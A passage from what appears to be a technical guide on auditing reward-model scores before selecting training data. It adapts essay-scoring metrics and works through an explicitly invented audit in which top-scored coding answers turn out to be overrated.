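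Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a minimum for PRMSE. They altered the machine's scores on one writing question in an English test and compared the students' final levels with those from human scoring. On a short version of the test, 98.8% of students got the same level from the unaltered machine scores as from human scoring. Adding noise that lowered the correlation by 30% reduced this agreement to 90.0% and gave a PRMSE of 0.46. A large shift in the mean gave a PRMSE of 0.66 and 92.2% agreement, while a spread about 50% too wide gave a similar PRMSE, 0.68, but 98.7% agreement. PRMSE therefore can't replace separate checks of the mean, the spread and the correlation.

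The PRMSE minimum of 0.70 shouldn't be used to decide whether a reward model is good enough for selection. Large individual errors matter in testing because each score affects one person, but a developer selecting training data only needs the selected group to be good. The invented model with r = 0.67 has a PRMSE of about 0.54, yet selecting with it would still improve a pool considerably. The over-compressed version with r = 0.80 has a PRMSE of 0.75.

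| Essay-scoring test | Usual limit | Use for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| SMD, divided by the label SD | Below 0.15 | Keep |
| Correlation | At least 0.70 | Report it, but allow for rater noise |
| QWK | At least 0.70 | Drop, because it penalizes a correct narrow spread |
| QWK compared with human agreement | Less than 0.10 lower | Drop, for the same reason |
| PRMSE | At least 0.70 | Report it, without the limit |

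Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two ratings each to estimate PRMSE, or about 500 if the correlation between raters is above 0.65. These responses must be a random sample, and a PRMSE above 1 means there are too few. The method also assumes that rater errors are random and unrelated to quality. Ratings near the ends of a scale break that assumption. Averaging only the ratings that agree best, as HelpSteer2 does, also breaks it, so an audit should keep every rating.

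### An audit of the invented model

The developer has 50,000 new responses, each to a different prompt, and wants the best 500 as training data. New raters label 1,000 random responses, plus 100 from the top 1 percent by score and 100 from the bottom 1 percent. The model and the results below are invented.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean gap | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Spread ratio and correlation | 0.67 and 0.67, each ± 0.02 |
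| Calibration slope | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| Reliability diagram, random sample | Inside the 95% band |
| Bottom 1 percent | Average score 0.55, average label 0.63 ± 0.07 |
| Top 1 percent | Average score 3.85, average label 3.35 ± 0.09 |

The extra labels show that the top 1 percent of responses are half a point worse than their scores. The first four rows would satisfy most people, because the scores are only slightly too low overall and their spread is right. The diagram didn't reveal the error at the top because the random sample had about ten responses there.

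Splitting the top band by prompt type shows the cause. Half of the answers in the band are to coding questions, which make up a quarter of the pool. The coding answers in the band have labels averaging 2.90, while the others average 3.80, each with a standard error of about 0.1. In the random sample, the mean gap for coding answers was −0.02, so the model overrates the coding answers it scores highest, but not coding answers in general.

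The developer keeps the 250 top-scored answers to other questions and has raters label 100 coding answers from just below the top band. These labels average 3.55, so the developer takes 250 coding answers from that range instead of the top band. The average label of the 500 selected responses should rise from 3.35 to about 3.68. Because the developer chose this range after seeing its labels, it is sensible to label a final sample of 50 from the selected set before training. The whole audit takes 1,350 labels.

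| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Mean gap more than two standard errors from 0 | Rule out a change of raters or prompts, then add a constant if a cut-off or an average depends on the scores |
| Spread ratio below 1 but equal to r | Leave the scores alone |
| Calibration slope clearly above or below 1 | Fit a least-squares line before using a cut-off; keep the same ranking |
| Reliability curve outside its band | Fit a curve, or use the average label in each part of the range |
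| Top band's labels lower than its scores but higher than the next band's | Select from the top, and use the average label as the forecast |
| Top band's labels lower than the next band's | Stop below the faulty range, or cap n in best-of-n |
| One prompt type or length fails | Correct it separately, or select those responses another way |
| A cut-off passes a very different share of a new pool | Reset it using labels from that pool |
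| New language model, prompts or reward model | Repeat the audit, starting with 100 random and 100 top-band labels |
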